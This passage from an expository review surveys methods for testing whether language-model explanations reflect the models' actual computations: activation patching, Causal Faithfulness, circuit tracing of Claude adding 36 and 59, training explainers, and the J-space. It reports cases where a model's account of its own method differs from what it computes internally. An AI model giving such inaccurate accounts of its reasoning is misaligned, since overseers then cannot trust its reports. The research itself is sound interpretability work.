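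These weaknesses make the low scores weaker evidence against the measures, since a low score may mean either that the measure failed or that the edit failed and left nothing to detect. Still, the study gives developers little reason to rely on any of the seven measures. It did not include robustness equivalence or feature importance agreement, which produce a verdict for a whole dataset and would have to be adapted to score single explanations.

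### Patching the same states

Researchers can also intervene on the model's internal states directly. *Activation patching* does this by copying a state from one run of a model into another, in three steps:

1. Run the model on a normal question and save its internal states. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on an altered question that leads to a different answer. This is the corrupted run.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace one internal state with the saved one, and see how far the original answer comes back.

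*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) measures the recovery with the model's score for the original answer in each run:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the score for "have fun" is 6 in the clean run, 2 in the corrupted run and 5 in the patched run, patching the state restored 3 of the 4 lost points, or 75%.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used patching to compare answers with explanations. They altered a few words of each question, then patched the state at every remaining token position and layer, one at a time. For each patch, they recorded how much it raised the probability of the original answer and, separately, the average probability of the tokens in the original explanation. Their score, *Causal Faithfulness*, is the cosine similarity between the two resulting grids of effects for each question. It works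 like CC-SHAP but also accounts for where in the network an effect occurs.

The tests used six Gemma 2 models and 100 examples per task. The table compares the two scores on CoS-E and ComVE, the task about statements that defy common sense.

| Model | CoS-E, CC-SHAP | CoS-E, patching | ComVE, CC-SHAP | ComVE, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, base | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.82 | −0.06 |
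| 2 billion, chat | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| 9 billion, base | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 9 billion, chat | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion, base | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| 27 billion, chat | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The smallest base model has a CC-SHAP score of 0.82 on ComVE and a patching score just below zero. The answer and explanation can evidently agree closely about which input words matter without any agreement about which internal states matter. On CoS-E, agreement was higher for token positions than for layers in all six models. For the 9-billion-parameter chat model, the score was 0.49 when Yeo and colleagues combined the effects at each position and 0.35 when they combined the effects in each layer.

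The study also suggests a limitation of the noise test. On ComVE, replacing words made the smallest chat model switch its preference from one answer to the other, as the researchers intended, but Gaussian noise left the two answers about equally probable. The noise seems to have made the task harder to understand instead of removing a particular reason for the answer.

Yeo and colleagues favour patching over Shapley values partly because patching ranked the altered words above the others in nearly 95% of cases, a much higher rate than Shapley values achieved. But this test favours patching by design, because the clean and corrupted runs differ only in the altered words, so restoring the earliest states at those words restores the whole output.

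This also raises the similarity between answer and explanation. Suppose the altered word's early state has an effect of 1 on both outputs. After that, the answer depends on one later state and the explanation on another, each with an effect of 0.6. The similarity is

1 / (1 + 0.6²) ≈ 0.74

although the two outputs have only the starting point in common. In one of the paper's examples, the 9-billion chat model explains that a loving couple makes the happiest child because it gives emotional support, and gets a score of 0.72. Without a comparison, such as the explanation of a different question that contains the same words, nobody can tell how much of that figure to credit to shared processing.

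A single state can also encode many kinds of information. In the bake sale question, which asked a model whether the rich man or the low-income man was incompetent, one state might encode both the man's wealth and his request for help. The answer could depend on the wealth and the explanation on the request. Patching replaces the entire state, so it would affect both outputs, and this would count as agreement. High agreement is therefore evidence that the answer and explanation draw on representations in the same places, but they may use different information from them.

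### Adding 36 and 59

A model's answer and its explanation can involve different reasoning steps even when every relevant input is the same. In 2025, Anthropic published an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95.

Researchers traced how groups of internal features influenced one another and the output, and found two parallel pathways. One estimated the size of the sum, while the other computed its last digit exactly from the final digits, 6 and 9. Together, these results determine the sum without carrying a 1. For example, if the sum is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95.

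When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the 3, the 5 and the 1. This method is correct, and a person might plausibly use it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of adding internally. T5 similarly learned to explain its answers from the explanations that crowd workers wrote for CoS-E.

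The explanation would probably pass the input-based tests. All four digits matter to the sum, and all four appear in the explanation. Enough noise in the digits would ruin both the answer and the explanation. If a researcher changed 59 to 53, the answer would become 89 and the explanation would presumably no longer mention a carry, so the two would still match. The explanation would also score well on simulatability, because anyone who follows the school method can predict Claude's answer to every sum Claude gets right.

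An intervention inside the model could distinguish the two methods. A researcher could run the model on 36 + 51, save the state that represents the last digit of the sum, which is 7, and copy it into the run for 36 + 59. A model that carries would then add 3 and 5 without a carry, since 6 + 1 doesn't produce one, and answer 87. A model with two parallel pathways would still estimate a sum between 88 and 97, combine this with the new last digit, and answer 97. Changing the question to 36 + 51 can't distinguish the methods, because both then give 87.

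Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, point out that the tracing method describes a substitute model whose parts are easier to interpret, and that such substitutes often reproduce the original's internal states imperfectly. Tracing one sum also doesn't show how often explanations go wrong. But a single clear case is enough to show that an answer and an explanation can depend on the same inputs and still involve different reasoning steps.

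### Training a model to explain its own computations

Claude's account of how it did addition was wrong, perhaps because nothing in its training rewarded accuracy about its own methods. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried rewarding that accuracy. They ran experiments on a target model and trained explainer models to state the results in words. They then tested whether a copy of the target learned to do this better than a different model did.

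One task was about activation patching. Given the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the model should continue with "France". If researchers insert an internal state from the same prompt about Rome, the continuation may change to "Italy" or stay the same. The explainer sees the prompt, the inserted state and its location, and must predict what happens. The other task used multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to say whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. These are the percentages of predictions that were entirely correct, with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the target:

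| Explainer | Result of patching | Result of removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Qwen3 explained itself better than Llama did after the same training. Before this training, Qwen3 predicted that removing a hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers changed. Qwen3 used whatever information it had about the influence of hints only after training.

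The trained Qwen3's advantage over Llama may have less to do with self-knowledge than it seems. Qwen3 could predict the effect of removing a hint by working out how it would answer the question without one, while another model would have to predict Qwen3's mistakes. Rerunning the decision this way doesn't require access to how Qwen3 reached its original answer.

A third task suggests that an explainer's similarity to the target model matters more than whether it is the same model. The explainer received a direction from inside the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and had to describe the kind of text that activates it. Out of 100, a copy of the target scored 76.2, and the older Llama 3 of the same size scored 77.0, which is not significantly different. Qwen3 scored 70.3. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 63.9, but its score rose to 74.1 when Li and colleagues first trained a layer to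 translate the small model's internal states into those of the large one. Much of the benefit of using a model to explain itself therefore seems to come from not having to translate its internal states.

Karvonen and colleagues' models, by contrast, predicted each other's reactions to edited prompts as well as their own. The two studies used models of the same size from the same two families, so the task is the most likely reason for the different results. Hints in multiple-choice questions are narrow and regular, so their effects may be easier to simulate than odd behaviour in real conversations.

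Li and colleagues kept the target fixed and trained only the copy, so the explainer was no longer quite the same model as the one it explained. They acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. Their results show that training can connect information about a model's computation to its reports, but not that this connection exists in an ordinary model explaining an answer about a hamburger.

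### Representations for reasoning and for report

A model's explanations can draw on its reasoning only if some internal states are available to both. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, looks for such states, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The method starts from what a model could say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calculates how a small change to the internal state *h* at layer *l* and position *t* affects the final state at the same or a later position *t*′, averaged over positions and 1,000 texts:

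*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

Combining *J*ₗ with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Pushing the state along the direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely to say "soccer" at some point, on average over many contexts. The researchers call this method the *Jacobian lens*, and they call the states that can be built from a small number of these directions the *J-space*.

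In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Before it answered, "soccer" was prominent in the J-space. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction and left the rest of the state unchanged, the model answered "rugby". This result alone isn't surprising, because they had chosen the directions for their effect on the model's words.

A second, more informative experiment split the model's full internal representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. Yet exchanging the inside parts of two concepts moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside parts. The 5% effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-space directions at their original values. Most of the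 model's representation of a concept seems to have no effect on whether the model reports that concept, except through the J-space.

The same representations also appear to contribute to reasoning. The model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", "nine" appeared in the J-space, and "seven" appeared in later layers. The paper reports that a model with a suppressed J-space still produces fluent text but struggles with more complex internal reasoning.

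The strongest evidence of a connection between what a model would say and what it does comes from a training experiment. The researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations also improved, although they had not trained that behaviour. Removing the newly learned representations from the J-space largely undid the improvement, so the training had changed behaviour mostly through those representations.

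But models also use information that isn't in the J-space. The researchers showed the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model predicted "unacceptable", so it had taken account of the grammar, but "adjective" did not appear in the J-space. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared there at three positions in the same passage. The grammar influenced both outputs, but it was in a reportable form only when the model was asked about it.

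Claude's addition might work in a similar way. The rough estimate and the last digit could stay outside the J-space while the model calculates, and "carry" might enter only when a user asks for the method. Researchers could test this by reading the J-space before and after that question. However, these readings miss concepts that take several tokens to write. The reports in these experiments were also mostly single words, and a shared representation of "rugby" is much simpler than a shared account of why one answer seemed better than another.

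### How much overlap counts as sharing

None of these studies provides a threshold above which an answer and an explanation share a mechanism, and a single threshold for all methods would make little sense. Any two outputs of one model will overlap somewhat because both require it to read the question, and even two measurements of the same output will rarely overlap completely.

Wu and Barez's work shows how large this second problem can be. They look for the smallest part of a model that can reproduce its answer to one question. For multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, 1.3% of the connections in a small Llama model recovered about 60% of its performance on average. But sometimes a search using the original question failed, while a search using a paraphrase found a part that worked for the original. If two searches for the same answer can return different connections,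 finding different connections for an answer and its explanation may be weak evidence that their mechanisms differ.

It would be more useful to place the overlap between a floor and a ceiling:

(observed − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor could be the overlap between the answer to a question and a translation of that question, which requires the model to read the same words but not to explain its choice. The ceiling could be the overlap between two searches for the same answer, starting from different paraphrases. If the floor is 0.20, the ceiling is 0.70 and the answer and explanation overlap by 0.34, the overlap is 0.28 of the way from the floor, where only the question is shared, to the ceiling, where the computation is shared. With a floor of 0.05 and a ceiling of 0.40, the same overlap would be 0.83 of the way, which would be much better evidence of a shared computation. For connections,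 chance is a very low floor, because two random sets of 1.3% of the small Llama's 386,713 connections would have only about 65 of roughly 5,000 in common.

A high value would still show only that the two outputs use the same parts of the model. To test whether the explanation depends on the reason for the answer, researchers would have to change that reason inside the model and see whether both outputs change accordingly. In the hamburger example, they could replace the model's representation of "friends" with that of "strangers" without altering the text of the question. If the model stopped choosing "have fun" and its explanation began to cite strangers, both would depend on that representation. They could then make the same replacement only while the model writes the explanation, after it has given its original answer. If the explanation still cited friends, it would probably be getting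 the word from somewhere else, such as the text of the question.

Each of these exchanges also needs a control like Eftekharizadeh's, in this case an equally large change along a direction unrelated to friends.
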